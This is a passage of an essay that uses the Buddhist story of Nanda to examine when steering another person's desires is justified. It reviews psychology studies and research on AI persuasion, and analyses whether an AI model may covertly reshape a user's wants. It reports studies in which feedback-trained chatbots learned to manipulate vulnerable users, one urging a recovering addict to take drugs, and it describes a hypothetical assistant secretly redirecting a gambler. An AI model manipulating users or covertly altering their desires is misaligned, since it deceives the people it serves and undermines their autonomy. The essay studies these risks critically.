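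The Buddha is talking here about ranking people, not changing them, and he says that bad judges harm themselves. But anyone who makes a monk's lust worse in order to cure it has to make a similar judgement. He must know that this monk will recover, when another who seems just like him might not. Isidatta's example makes the judgement even harder, because he was a contented husband who reached the same spiritual level as his celibate brother. Nobody could therefore assume, without knowing Nanda well, that his marriage would hold him back.

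The Udāna does not make clear how much the Buddha knew about Nanda beforehand. He heard of Nanda's trouble from another monk and asked Nanda what was wrong. A teacher may ask a question whose answer he knows, so this doesn't rule out foresight, but it isn't evidence of it either.

The Buddha's freedom from desire is easier to find in the texts. He tells Jāṇussoṇin that he did not claim to be awakened while he still found any of the seven sexual fetters in himself. A guide who still desired the nymphs might have prolonged the visit. A more serious risk is that a teacher who wants something from a pupil has a motive for leaving the new craving in place, like the merchant in the donkey story, who wanted his pottery carried. Buddhists hold that an awakened person has no such wants. An outsider might add that the Buddha also led a religious order, which stood to gain when a nobleman from his own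 family stayed in it.

The Buddha also remained responsible for Nanda. As guarantor, he was bound by his promise until Nanda's mind was free, and in the northern version he followed the trip to heaven with a trip to hell and a long lecture. This matters because the promise gave Nanda a motive that the Buddha regarded as a serious obstacle. If the Buddha had lost interest once Nanda agreed to stay, Nanda would have been left with a fault he had not had before. The Udāna is weaker evidence of this continued responsibility, because there the Buddha does nothing for Nanda between their return and Nanda's awakening, and Nanda's friends are the ones who disturb the bargain.

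### Extending the permission to bodhisattvas

The *Upāyakauśalya Sūtra*, or "Skill in Means Sūtra", is a Mahāyāna scripture that *Love and Enlightenment* (Lam 2009) dates to around the first century CE. In one of its stories, a young brahmin named Jyotis has lived as a celibate in the forest for forty-two thousand years. He visits a city, where a water-carrier falls in love with him and says she will die if she cannot have him. He pulls himself away, but after seven steps he feels compassion for her. He reflects that he may go to hell for breaking his vow, but that he can bear it. "Let this woman not die, but be happy", he thinks. He goes back, takes her by the hand and lives with her for twelve years before returning to his practice. When he dies, he is reborn in heaven. The Buddha reveals that he was Jyotis, and that the woman is now his wife, Yasodharā.

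Jyotis was not yet a buddha, and in Lam's account he has no special knowledge of the woman's mind. His compassion and his willingness to suffer for what he does justify him. Unlike the Buddha in Nanda's story, he gives the woman what she wants and does not try to redirect her desire. He also takes the risk himself. In the northern version of Nanda's story, the cauldron in hell was meant for Nanda, and the Buddha risked much less than he did.

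Another story in the sūtra is closer to Nanda's in that lust does someone good. According to the outline in Lotus Underground's *The practice of upāya*, a young woman named Dakṣiṇottarā burns up with desire for Priyaṃkara, but she is reborn as a god because he is a bodhisattva. The outline does not suggest that Priyaṃkara planned this.

The sūtra limits who may learn from these stories. At the end, the Buddha tells his listeners to keep the teaching secret from inferior people with little merit, and says that only a bodhisattva is fit to be trained in it. Cheung reads this as both a real warning and a rhetorical device, and notes that Buddhists have copied and distributed the text openly.

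Lam adds further limits. He cites the scholar Peter Harvey, who says tradition permits a lay bodhisattva to sleep with a woman to bring her under his good influence, provided she is unmarried and strongly desires him. Lam himself thinks skilful means may be unsuitable where a carer has too much power over the person in care, because people easily persuade themselves that sexual misconduct is a form of healing. He also holds that compassionate people never impose the Buddha's teaching on others. The Buddha's treatment of Nanda looks doubtful by these standards, because he was the founder of the order and Nanda's elder brother, and in the poem he had already pushed Nanda into becoming a monk.

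Scholars disagree about whether anyone less advanced may use skilful means. Cheung quotes Peggy Morgan, who reserves them for "those already perfect in ethics and insight". Keown similarly thinks the stories should be interpreted, not simply imitated. Reeves replies that advanced bodhisattvas are not the only ones who use skilful means in the *Lotus Sūtra*, and he sees the stories as examples for ordinary people. Cheung agrees with Reeves, provided that would-be helpers ask themselves whether they know how to help and know the person they are helping.

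Cheung's example of failure comes from the work of Ernesto Sirolli, who was employed in the 1970s by an Italian organisation that taught Zambians to grow tomatoes. Hippos ate the crop overnight, and the local people explained that this was why they did little farming. Sirolli later made it a principle to go only where people had invited him. The example shows how good intentions can fail when helpers don't ask enough questions, though it involves no deception.

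The psychotherapist Milton Erickson did better with a suicidal patient who was fixated on the gap between her front teeth. He persuaded her to use the gap playfully, which helped her win over the person she was attracted to. Cheung believes she would have refused if he had explained his plan. Erickson had long clinical experience and had listened to her carefully, so perhaps a good therapist can sometimes manage without a buddha's insight, though one success does not show how often such plans go wrong.

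Cheung also observes that the father and the physician in the *Lotus* use deception only after another approach fails, and that the people they deceive later learn the truth. Federman likewise finds that the *Lotus* parables he analyses end with someone revealing the truth and justifying the trick, unlike the story in the Udāna.

### Teachers who believe they qualify

As an example of how badly this can go, Cheung cites Marin's account "Spiritual Obedience", in which the Tibetan teacher Chögyam Trungpa had two students forcibly stripped as an exercise of what was known as "crazy wisdom". Cheung compares him with the Chinese Chan master Linji, who shouted at his students and hit them with a stick. A defender could say that both men were using skilful means to free people from attachment to themselves and to social convention. Yet most outsiders find the stripping unacceptable, and Cheung notes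 that it could be grounds for a lawsuit.

The defence would be the same whether Trungpa was a great bodhisattva or a bully. His students could hardly challenge it, because any objection could count as a sign of the attachment he was trying to remove. Goodman's distinction between spiritual teachers and politicians does not help either, since Trungpa was a spiritual teacher.

The discourse about Migasālā can make this problem worse. If people without the Buddha's insight should not judge others, they are not qualified to decide who else has it. Federman describes a similar difficulty in the *Lotus*, where only buddhas can understand a buddha's wisdom and everyone else has to rely on faith. A student who accepts this has no protection against a fraud, or against a sincere teacher who is mistaken about himself.

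Some defenders of skilful means take seriously the fear that "anything goes". In *Skillful Means*, Scarangello, an adviser to the Japanese Buddhist organisation Rissho Kosei-kai, admits that history gives this fear some support, and he quotes a Japanese proverb that a lie is also a skilful means. He replies that the scriptures require skilful means and wisdom to work together, like the two wings of a bird. He also compares skilful means to a bridge. The person crossing may not know where it leads, but the builder must know, and must be standing firmly on the far side, which is enlightenment. Builders must also examine themselves and what they are capable of, and the people they help should afterwards come to understand the principles behind the help.

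Cheung agrees that skilful means are not "a free pass to deceive others", and he warns ordinary people against thinking they can break any precept. But he thinks it is wrong to wait for perfect insight before helping anyone, just as someone who sees a child falling should catch it before asking questions.

These replies describe a good teacher, but they mostly leave it to the teacher to decide whether he is one. A deluded teacher can examine himself and be satisfied. Schulzer considers deception illicit if its purpose does not benefit the person deceived. Other people can apply this test more easily, because they can often see who is getting the money, sex or obedience.

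### The conditions

None of these texts gives a complete list of conditions. The list below combines the Buddha's supposed qualifications with the limits on bodhisattvas and the lessons of misuse. People who want to change someone else's desires should meet all of them:

1. They know this particular person well enough to predict how the new desire will affect him or her.
2. They do not stand to gain money, sex, work or loyalty from the new desire.
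3. They are acting for the person's own good, and they understand that good from experience.
4. They have tried more open methods first, unless the danger is too urgent.
5. They intend the new desire to be temporary and have a realistic way of ending it.
6. They do not use force, and the person is free to refuse or leave.
7. They bear as much of the risk as they can themselves.
8. They remain responsible until the person is free of the new desire, and they keep any promise they have made.
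9. They explain afterwards what they did and why.
10. They let someone who does not depend on them check whether they are meeting the other conditions. The texts discussed here do not ask for this, but without it the person has to take their word for their knowledge and motives.

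## Is there evidence that desires can be steered this way?

Psychologists have tested separate steps of the Buddha's method, but no experiment has tested the whole sequence, in which a lovesick man is shown something more desirable, told he can have it if he stays celibate, and ends up wanting neither. Some have asked whether people think less of their partners after looking at very attractive strangers, as Nanda did when he saw the nymphs. Others have asked whether a reward can keep people at an activity they would rather give up, and whether they still care about the activity once the reward is gone. The studies below hardly address Nanda's shame and his discovery that heaven ends, which turned him against the nymphs.

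### Centrefolds and partners

The best-known test of the first step is Kenrick, Gutierres and Goldberg's *Influence of Popular Erotica on Judgments of Strangers and Mates* (1989). They told heterosexual men and women that the study was about judgements of controversial art. Some then looked at abstract paintings and the others at nude centrefolds, from magazines such as *Playboy* for the men and *Playgirl* for the women. Afterwards they answered questions about their partners. The men who had seen the centrefolds reported less attraction to and love for their partners than the men who had seen the paintings. The women's answers showed no such difference.

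Kenrick told Slate (2016) that he was interested in the contrast effect. If you put your hand in cold water, the next thing you touch feels warmer than it is. He thought beauty might work the same way, and in 1977 he had found that male students rated a photograph of an average-looking woman lower after watching an episode of *Charlie's Angels*. He also had an evolutionary explanation for the centrefold result. The pictures may have led the men to believe they had more and better possible mates, which made them less committed to the one they had.

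This is close to what Nanda says in heaven, where he loses interest in his wife as soon as he sees the nymphs. But the study included only thirty men, and in a sample that small a few unusual people can produce a large difference by chance.

Balzarini, Dobson, Chin and Campbell (2017) repeated the experiment in *Does Exposure to Erotica Reduce Attraction and Love for Romantic Partners in Men?* The first three were students who chose it for a class project. They expected to find the effect and hoped to extend it by measuring people's physical responses to their partners. Kenrick advised them to use recent centrefolds. They ran the experiment online three times. *3 Studies Refute Idea that Exposure to Sexy Centerfolds Harms Men’s Relationships* (Lehmiller, 2016) reports that each time, at least 120 men and 90 women looked at either sixteen centrefolds or sixteen abstract artworks. The researchers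 preregistered the studies, recording their plans in advance so that they could not quietly adjust the analysis to get a result.

They found no effect on love or attraction, in men or in women. Combining their results with Kenrick's did not support the original finding either. In an interview with Dolan (2017), *Study: Exposure to pornography doesn’t reduce attraction and love for romantic partners*, Balzarini called the original effects "fairly large" and suggested that the small sample might have inflated them. She said the true effect may be very small or nonexistent.

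Kenrick, who had reviewed the paper for the journal, told Slate that he was "shocked" but praised the new work. He suggested that online participants may have been distracted, embarrassed to look at nudes in a café, or jaded from doing too many psychology studies. He also wondered whether pornography had become so common that a centrefold no longer makes any difference. These explanations are possible, but they don't help the Buddha's defenders much, because an effect that disappears when someone is sitting in a café is not a strong one.

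McLean (2025), in *Shiver Me Timbers!*, randomly assigned 144 people in relationships to watch half an hour of a pornographic pirate film, *Pirates of the Caribbean* or an animated family film about pirates. McLean then asked them, among many other things, how attractive they found their partner, how attractive the partner was to other people and how desirable the partner would be as a date. The three answers together gave a score between 3 and 27. Brown (2025), in *Pirate Porn Study Finds No Difference in Sexual Attitudes*, reports that heterosexual men's scores averaged 16.9 after the pornography, 21.75 after *Pirates of the Caribbean* and 22.39 after the animation.

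That is a big gap, and McLean had not predicted it. But only about 47 of the 144 people were men, which leaves at most about sixteen heterosexual men for each film, so the study has the same weakness as Kenrick's. McLean also measured many outcomes, and some of the other differences are hard to take seriously. For example, people who watched *Pirates of the Caribbean* were less uncertain about their partners than those who watched the animation. When researchers compare small groups on dozens of questions, they can expect to find a few differences by chance.

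Brown points out that the men may have been reacting to attractive women rather than to pornography. This is a good objection to using the study against pornography, but it would not matter for Nanda, who saw beautiful women and no sex. Sculley and Watkins (2022), in *The Great Porn Experiment V2.0*, provide some evidence on this point. They showed heterosexual men pictures of attractive women, either nude or clothed, and had them rate the same faces and bodies twice. The men found familiar bodies less attractive the second time, whether the pictures they had seen were nude or clothed. However, these "familiar" women were strangers whom the men had already rated once, and a man may tire of a stranger's photograph more easily than of his wife.

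The researchers who asked about partners did so straight after showing the pictures or the film. Brown would like to see a study in which participants are asked again an hour, a day or a week later. The same question of duration applies to Nanda, whose longing for Sundarī might have been outshone only for a while, like Aśvaghoṣa's lamp. If the men's attraction to their partners returned by the next day, the centrefolds would not have freed them from it.

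There is a little evidence about longer periods. The sociologist Sam Perry, whose work Slate describes, used interviews with more than a thousand Americans in 2006 and again in 2012. Those who used more pornography in 2006 tended to be less happy with their marriages six years later, even when Perry compared people whose marriages had started out equally good. But they may not have been less happy because they compared their spouses with the people on screen. They may have felt ashamed, or their spouses may have found out and been angry. In-Mind's *A primer on porn and relationships* mentions a small experiment in which people who gave up pornography for three weeks reported more commitment to their partners than people who gave up a favourite food. The contrast effect could explain this, but so could people feeling they had made a sacrifice for their partners.

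So the evidence for the first step is weak, at least for pictures. The Buddha's offer differed from a picture because he told Nanda that he could have the nymphs, whereas nobody in these experiments had reason to think that a centrefold was available. According to the review *Pair-Bonded Relationships and Romantic Alternatives*, people in relationships may be unfaithful particularly when they can actually obtain an attractive alternative. The review also describes research in which people go to great lengths to protect their relationships from such temptations. Aśvaghoṣa's Nanda shows both tendencies, defending his wife loyally when the Buddha compares her to a monkey and forgetting her when he sees the nymphs. An experiment that offered people a real and better partner might produce a much larger effect than a magazine does, but it would be difficult to get ethical approval for it.

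### Rewards and interest in the task

The last step requires Nanda to care about the training itself after practising for a prize. But psychologists have found that a reward can make people less interested in what they do to earn it.

Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) described the classic case in *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward*. They studied 51 nursery school children, aged three to five, who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a "Good Player" certificate, with a gold seal and a ribbon, for making drawings. They gave others the same certificate as a surprise after they had drawn, and gave a third group nothing. A week or two later, the pens were back in the classroom and the children could play with whatever they liked. Those who had drawn for a promised certificate now spent about 9% of their time drawing, compared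 with about 17% for those who had got nothing and 18% for those who had got a surprise.

The certificate did no harm when it came as a surprise, so the problem was drawing in order to get it. The researchers thought that the children had looked back on their own behaviour and concluded that they drew to get certificates, so they had less reason to draw without one.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 experiments. Its main measure of interest was how much people continued with a task after the reward ended, when they were free to do something else. Interest was 0.40 standard deviations lower (a unit based on how much people ordinarily differ from one another) when people had earned a reward just for taking part, 0.36 lower when they had earned it for finishing and 0.28 lower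 when they had earned it for doing well. These effects are modest. Praise raised interest by 0.33 standard deviations.

This seems to count against the Buddha's method, because he promised Nanda the reward in advance and made it depend on keeping to the training, the kind of arrangement that reduced interest. If the nymphs had worked like the certificates, Nanda would have cared even less about the holy life after giving them up.

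However, Nanda took no delight in the holy life, so he had little interest for a reward to destroy. The nursery children already loved drawing, and Deci and colleagues found that rewards reduced interest in enjoyable tasks but not in dull ones. Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001), who disputed their general conclusion in *Pervasive Negative Effects of Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*, found that rewards could even increase the time people chose to spend on tasks that had not interested them at first. MacIntyre's seven-year-old, who has no particular wish to learn chess, is in much the same position as Nanda. Promising nymphs to a monk who already enjoyed meditating would have been riskier.

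In Lepper and his colleagues' explanation, children lose interest in drawing when they notice that they are doing it for certificates. By the same reasoning, Nanda should have lost interest in practising when Ānanda made him notice that he was doing it for nymphs. In the story he loses interest in the nymphs instead. Perhaps shame makes the difference, since Nanda finds it disgraceful to work for his prize and the children saw nothing wrong with working for theirs. This is speculation, but an experiment with adults could check it fairly easily.

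### Paying people to abstain

Addiction clinics sometimes reward people for giving up what they crave, a method called contingency management. It is the nearest modern equivalent to the second step, in which the prize keeps Nanda celibate. Patients give regular urine or breath samples and receive a voucher or a chance to win a prize for each drug-free sample.

Rewarding people for abstinence works fairly well while the rewards last. Petry, Peirce, Stitzer and colleagues (2005) tested it with 415 users of cocaine and similar drugs, in *Effect of Prize-Based Incentives on Outcomes in Stimulant Abusers in Outpatient Psychosocial Treatment Programs*. Of the patients who could win prizes, 18.7% stayed abstinent for all twelve weeks, compared with 4.9% of those who had only the usual treatment. Bolívar, Klemperer, Coleman and colleagues (2021) reviewed trials with people taking medication for opioid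 addiction, in *Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder*. At the end of treatment, the rewards had improved abstinence by 0.58 standard deviations, a larger effect than most psychological treatments achieve.

It is less clear what happens when the rewards stop. In *Prize-Based Contingency Management for the Treatment of Substance Abusers*, Benishek, Dugosh, Kirby and colleagues (2014) found an effect of 0.46 standard deviations at the end of treatment and 0.33 up to three months later, but the effect had gone by six months. *Long-Term Efficacy of Contingency Management Treatment* (Ginley, Pfund, Rash and colleagues, 2021) is a little more encouraging. It combined 23 trials that tested patients for drugs up to a year after treatment, and found the odds of abstinence were still about a fifth higher among those who had received rewards.

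The results for smoking last better. Volpp, Troxel, Pauly and colleagues (2009), in *A Randomized, Controlled Trial of Financial Incentives for Smoking Cessation*, offered employees of a large American company up to $750 to stop smoking. These were the rates of abstinence among the 878 people in the trial:

| | Offered money | Not offered money |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or 12 months after joining, when the last payment was due | 14.7% | 5.0% |
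| 15 or 18 months after joining, six months later | 9.4% | 3.6% |

The quit rate among those offered money fell by about a third after the payments ended, but stayed more than twice as high as in the other group. Notley, Gentry, Livingstone-Banks and colleagues (2025) reviewed many such trials in *Incentives for Smoking Cessation* and estimated that about ten in every hundred smokers stop for six months or more if they are paid to, compared with seven in every hundred otherwise.

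These trials support the second step by showing that a reward can keep some people abstinent for months, long enough for a teacher or therapist to work with them. The trials are also somewhat reassuring about the damage that Deci and colleagues found. If payment had destroyed people's own reasons for abstaining, they should have done worse after the payments ended than people who had never been paid, and on the whole they did not.

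But most people in these trials did not abstain even when offered a reward, and many of those who did went back to the drug. A clean urine sample also shows only that a patient has not taken the drug recently, not that he has stopped wanting it. After his return from heaven, Aśvaghoṣa's Nanda was similarly restrained in his conduct but still burning with desire.

The rewards also differ in kind from the Buddha's. Vouchers have little to do with cocaine, whereas the Buddha promised Nanda more women for giving up one. Doctors do treat smokers with nicotine, in patches and gum, but they use it to satisfy the craving in a milder form that is easier to give up. The Buddha
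 made Nanda's craving stronger first, which doctors do not try to do.

Timing is another reason to doubt that the promise of nymphs would work. Lussier, Heil, Mongeon and colleagues (2006) found in *A Meta-Analysis of Voucher-Based Reinforcement Therapy for Substance Use Disorders* that vouchers worked better when patients received them immediately. Nanda would have had to wait until he died. Either the size of the reward made up for the delay, or the storytellers trusted distant rewards more than modern clinics do.

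Finally, the patients in these trials have usually come to the clinic because they want to stop, and the staff tell them what the reward is for. The trials therefore don't show whether a reward would work on someone who did not want the cure and did not know he was getting one.

### Chatbots that persuade

In Aśvaghoṣa's poem, the promise of nymphs replaced Nanda's craving for his wife with a new one, which he gave up after Ānanda argued openly against it. Recent experiments with AI chatbots allow a rough comparison between open argument and hidden influence, though they studied opinions rather than cravings.

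In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a study with 3,160 people. Their chatbot argued against the users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot was openly persuasive moved it by 21 points.

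This result is more encouraging for Ānanda's approach, which was to tell Nanda frankly what he thought was wrong with the nymphs, than for attempts to change people gradually without their noticing. But the two conditions differed in more than secrecy. The open conversations were about the policy throughout, while the hidden arguments could be made only when the subject came up, and people may not discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often. The Buddha's method was also very different from making a few quiet remarks over eight weeks. He showed Nanda an overwhelming sight, and he may not have hidden his purpose at all.

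Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, studied what people do as well as what they think. Their AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Giving money goes further than changing an answer on a questionnaire, but a donor may have wanted to help all along and needed only to hear of a good cause. Getting people to act on a desire they already have is much easier than giving them a new one, and is different from removing an old one.

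### Can AI change what people want?

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 measure whether chatbots or recommender systems (software that chooses what people see on shopping, video and music sites) change people's desires. Researchers more often measure opinions, clicks or time spent. A click may not reflect a desire, since a person may click on something only because it is there.

Kirk, Davidson, Saunders and colleagues (2025) report the most relevant experiment in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In trials with 3,532 people, some lasting a month, they adjusted a chatbot's internal workings to make it more or less relationship-seeking. With repeated use, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less but became more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A month of regular conversations had no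 measurable benefit for their psychological or social wellbeing.

Here an AI system did seem to create a desire, one that grew as the pleasure declined. A Buddhist would recognise this as craving. The finding supports only the part of Nanda's story in which someone acquires a new desire by another's design. The researchers were studying how attachment forms, not how to cure it, and nobody was using the chatbot to drive out an older desire.

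Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025) found something similar but less conclusive in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But people largely chose how much to use it, so those who were already lonely or dependent may have used it more.

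In an older study of recommender systems, *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt, Curley and colleagues (2018) showed people ratings that supposedly predicted how much they would like certain songs. In the first experiment the ratings were random, but people still offered more money for the songs with higher ratings, even after the researchers had allowed for their tastes. The amount people offer is a better measure of wanting than a click, because it shows how much they want the song. But a small change in what people would pay for a song is very different from a change in what they want from life, and the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasted.

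Williams, Carroll, Narang and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to win approval from simulated users. The chatbots learned to manipulate the users who were easiest to influence, even when these were only 2% of the total, and to behave normally with the rest. In one example, a chatbot encouraged a recovering addict to take drugs because it had learned that feeding the craving earned approval. The study shows that such training can make a chatbot manipulative, but because the users were simulated, it cannot show how far a real person's desires would have changed.

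## Does the story license an AI to steer people's desires?

Suppose a man named Marek bets on football every night and has lost most of his savings. An AI assistant on his phone plans his week and records his runs. One day it starts showing him a league table of local runners. It congratulates him when he climbs a place and tells him who has overtaken him. Only runs before seven in the morning count, so a late night of betting costs him places. Within a month Marek cares more about the table than about betting. The assistant has predicted that he will stop betting and later tire of the table too.

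The plan closely follows the Buddha's treatment of Nanda, with the table in place of the nymphs and the early mornings in place of the holy life. The assistant could also copy Ānanda by reminding Marek that every score resets to zero at the end of the season.

### What Marek asked for and what he knows

Whether the assistant treats Marek acceptably depends a good deal on whether he asked for help and whether he knows the method.

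| | Marek knows the method | Marek does not know the method |
|---|---|---|
| He asked for help | The assistant carries out a plan he has accepted | The assistant pursues his aim by a means he might have refused |
| He did not ask | The assistant makes him an offer he can turn down | The assistant chooses both the aim and the means |

If Marek asked for this and knows how it works, there is little to object to. He resembles the woman in Callard's example who rewards herself with chocolate for sitting through a symphony, except that he has asked someone else to give the rewards. The method can still work when the person knows about it. Plenty of people know that a streak counter in a language app is a trick and still practise at midnight to keep their streak. The patients in the addiction trials also knew what their vouchers were for.

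If Marek asked for help to stop betting but doesn't know the assistant's plan, he has not agreed to a new obsession, even if the assistant can say it is only doing what he wanted. A patient who asks a doctor for pain relief has not agreed to every drug that relieves pain. Secrecy also deprives the assistant of information. If it had described the plan, Marek might have mentioned that he once starved himself to make the weight for a rowing crew and should not go near rankings.

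The Buddha's offer to Nanda belongs mostly in the bottom right corner of the table, since Nanda had not asked for a cure before the Buddha took him to heaven. The fit is imperfect because Nanda knew he had made a bargain and understood its terms, though not its purpose. If Marek thinks he has simply taken up running, he knows less than Nanda did.

Marek also differs from Nanda in a way that makes the assistant's steering easier to justify. Like Cheung's smoker, compulsive gamblers often want to stop, at least in the morning, whereas Nanda did not want to stop loving his wife.

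### Three Nandas

A small model shows why it is hard to say whose wishes should be followed. In the model, Nanda gives each of two outcomes a score out of ten at three stages of the story.

| | Going home | Staying in the monastery |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda who misses his wife | 10 | 2 |
| Nanda who wants the nymphs | 1 | 8 |
| Awakened Nanda | 0 | 10 |

The numbers are invented. If the Buddha leaves Nanda alone, he goes home, and if the Buddha steers him, he stays.

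The steering is wrong by the preferences of the Nanda who misses his wife, because it replaces an outcome worth 10 to him with one worth 2. It is right by the preferences of the awakened Nanda, who values the steered outcome at 10 and the alternative at 0. A rule that the steering must leave no Nanda worse off would also forbid it, because the Nanda who misses his wife loses eight points, however much the others gain.

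Adding up the columns is less fair than it seems. Staying scores 20 and going home 11, which favors steering, but two of the three Nandas exist only because the Buddha steered. If he had left Nanda alone, there might have been a Nanda of fifty who was still fond of his wife and a Nanda of seventy who couldn't imagine life without her, and the totals leave out their scores. Anyone could justify steering a person this way by counting only the selves that the steering created.

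The remaining opinion is the awakened Nanda's, on which the Buddha's defenders usually rely. Suppose a company builds a companion app and trains it to make people love it. A new user scores evenings with her friends 10 and evenings with the app 2. After some weeks she is hooked, and scores her friends 1 and the app 8. After a year she is devoted to the app, and scores her friends 0 and the app 10. Her scores match Nanda's at each stage, from his earlier selves to the awakened one. So if the awakened Nanda's approval is enough to justify what the Buddha did, the devoted user's approval also justifies what the company did.

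Most people will feel that the cases are different, and they probably are. The scores are identical, so any difference must come from something else.

### Whose preferences should an AI satisfy?

AI researchers have run into the same difficulty. Developers usually train a system to raise a score that represents what people want, and they treat what people want as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, a person is in some "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the person judges what happens. Each cognitive state has its own scoring rule, or reward function. The system's actions may change the person's cognitive state as well as the world, and the person then judges by a different rule.

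One of their examples concerns Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to order fast food, and it is unclear which request the assistant should obey. Now suppose developers trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and it found that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well. Alice would end up eating badly without guilt, and she would be truly satisfied. An assistant could similarly "cure" Marek by making him content to lose money.

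Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count. Four of them bear directly on Nanda.

| Rule | How it judges the steering of Nanda |
|---|---|
| Initial reward: use the scores the person has at the start | Wrong, by 10 to 2 |
| Real-time reward: let each self score the period he lives through | Slightly worse than leaving him alone |
| Final reward: let the self at the end score everything | Exactly as good as leaving him alone |
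| Unambiguous desirability: no reachable self may do worse than if the system had done nothing | Not allowed |

The two middle rows need explaining. Under real-time reward, a Nanda who goes home and stays in love scores 10 in every period. A steered Nanda scores 2, then 8, then 10 from then on, so he stays ten points behind. But if the awakened Nanda scored his life at 11 instead of 10, he would catch up after ten periods at that score and then pull ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two sets of preferences and an irreversible change. If the new preferences yield a higher average score in the long run than the old ones could, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring about the change.

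Final reward is a tie because each outcome is rated by the Nanda it produces. The husband at home gives his life 10, and so does the awakened monk. A system that followed this rule would try to produce whichever self gives the highest rating. If the awakened Nanda were slightly more enthusiastic, it would steer him toward awakening. It would also steer people toward a companion app if they would become more devoted to it than they had ever been to their friends. Carroll and colleagues say that the rule gives "carte blanche for influence incentives". They also think it resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, because people rate an answer after it has already influenced them.

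Going by the scores that people have at the start would rule out ever helping a person change, though it might seem safest. In another of the paper's examples, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a man named Charlie, who approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot keeps serving those preferences, it will encourage the patterns even if he would have come to question them. The rule can also make people unhappy. Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there.

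The strictest of the four rules, unambiguous desirability, gives every self a veto. A policy π is acceptable only if EU<sub>θ</sub>(π) ≥ EU<sub>θ</sub>(doing nothing) for every cognitive state θ that the person could reach, where EU<sub>θ</sub> is the total score a person in that state would expect to give. This protects the lovesick Nanda, and it would have protected the devoted user of the companion app before she became devoted. However, doing nothing always satisfies the rule, and it is often the only option that does.

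What the rule allows also depends on what would have happened without intervention. If Nanda would have gone home by himself, the Buddha may not keep him. But if he would have stayed, out of shame at taking off the robe, the rule would have barred anyone from helping him go home, because the awakened Nanda would lose ten points by it. The veto preserves whatever was going to happen anyway, including a compulsive gambler's continued gambling.

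Carroll and colleagues give a pair of examples that make the same point as Nanda and the companion app. In one, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He doesn't want this, but if it happens he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. In the other, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged, but once she is exercising she will be glad and want the trainer to do it again. Diana scores the nudge at -100 when she is tired and 100 when she is energised, and Bob's scores for the conspiracy theories change in the same way. The two cases are mathematically identical, yet most people would let the trainer nudge Diana and would not let anyone convert Bob. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no general formula can be relied on to find the right answer from the scores alone, so somebody has to make a moral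 judgement about the content of the change.

Carroll and colleagues use reward functions that score what the system does and can express a person's wishes about their own future wishes only indirectly. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest that adding such wishes could help to capture personal autonomy. Adding them would distinguish Marek, the gambler who says "I want to stop wanting this," from Nanda, who never said that he wanted to stop wanting his wife.

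### Limits on how far a system may change someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, take up the problem where Carroll and colleagues left it. They start from the view that influence on preferences is "neither bad nor avoidable", so they look for limits on it. They divide preferences into layers, from passing urges through practical goals and a sense of who one is to general values. A system may try to improve a person's life, but only within five constraints:

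- It must not set the layers against one another for long.
- The person must still endorse what happened when looking back at the end.
- It may change the person's preferences only by a limited amount, and only at a limited speed, compared with some baseline.
- It must not increase factual errors in the beliefs on which the preferences rest.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep the person's options open.

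The second constraint is a stricter form of the last-self test. Kanwal and Tran count it against a system if the later self would have preferred a "readily available revision" of what happened. So it isn't enough that Marek is glad he stopped betting. If an open method would have worked as well, he may wish the assistant had used it.

The other constraints do fairly well at ruling out the companion app, which moves its users far from where they would have been and narrows their lives. But the Buddha's method fails them too. He changed Nanda's desires in a moment, which would break almost any limit on the speed of change, and for some time afterwards those desires conflicted with Nanda's conduct. In the poem, the Buddha's offer also probably strengthened Nanda's mistaken belief about heaven. Ānanda's later correction would not excuse this, because Kanwal and Tran's rule applies at every step.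 Ānanda's conversation with Nanda would easily satisfy the constraints.

A defender of the Buddha could reply that the limits are too tight, and Kanwal and Tran partly agree. They do not set figures for any of the limits. They also admit that comparing a person with how he would have been without the system works badly when he is already on a harmful course, such as addiction. In education, they suggest comparing an AI tutor with a human one. By that standard, an assistant could move Marek as far and as fast as a good addiction counsellor would. This is sensible, but it depends on what a good counsellor may do, and few would set out to give a patient a second compulsion without telling him.

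### The case for a licence

Someone who thinks the story does license an AI to steer desires can answer the companion app example by pointing out that nobody could bribe Nanda afterwards, with nymphs or anything else. The Buddha had used Nanda's lust to move him, and by the end there was no lust left to use, so the Buddha had given up his hold over Nanda. The companion app's users, by contrast, become easier to move the longer they stay. The two cases have the same scores but leave people with very different amounts of freedom. One could check this by seeing whether Marek, a year later, can ignore the league table and the assistant without feeling any pull.

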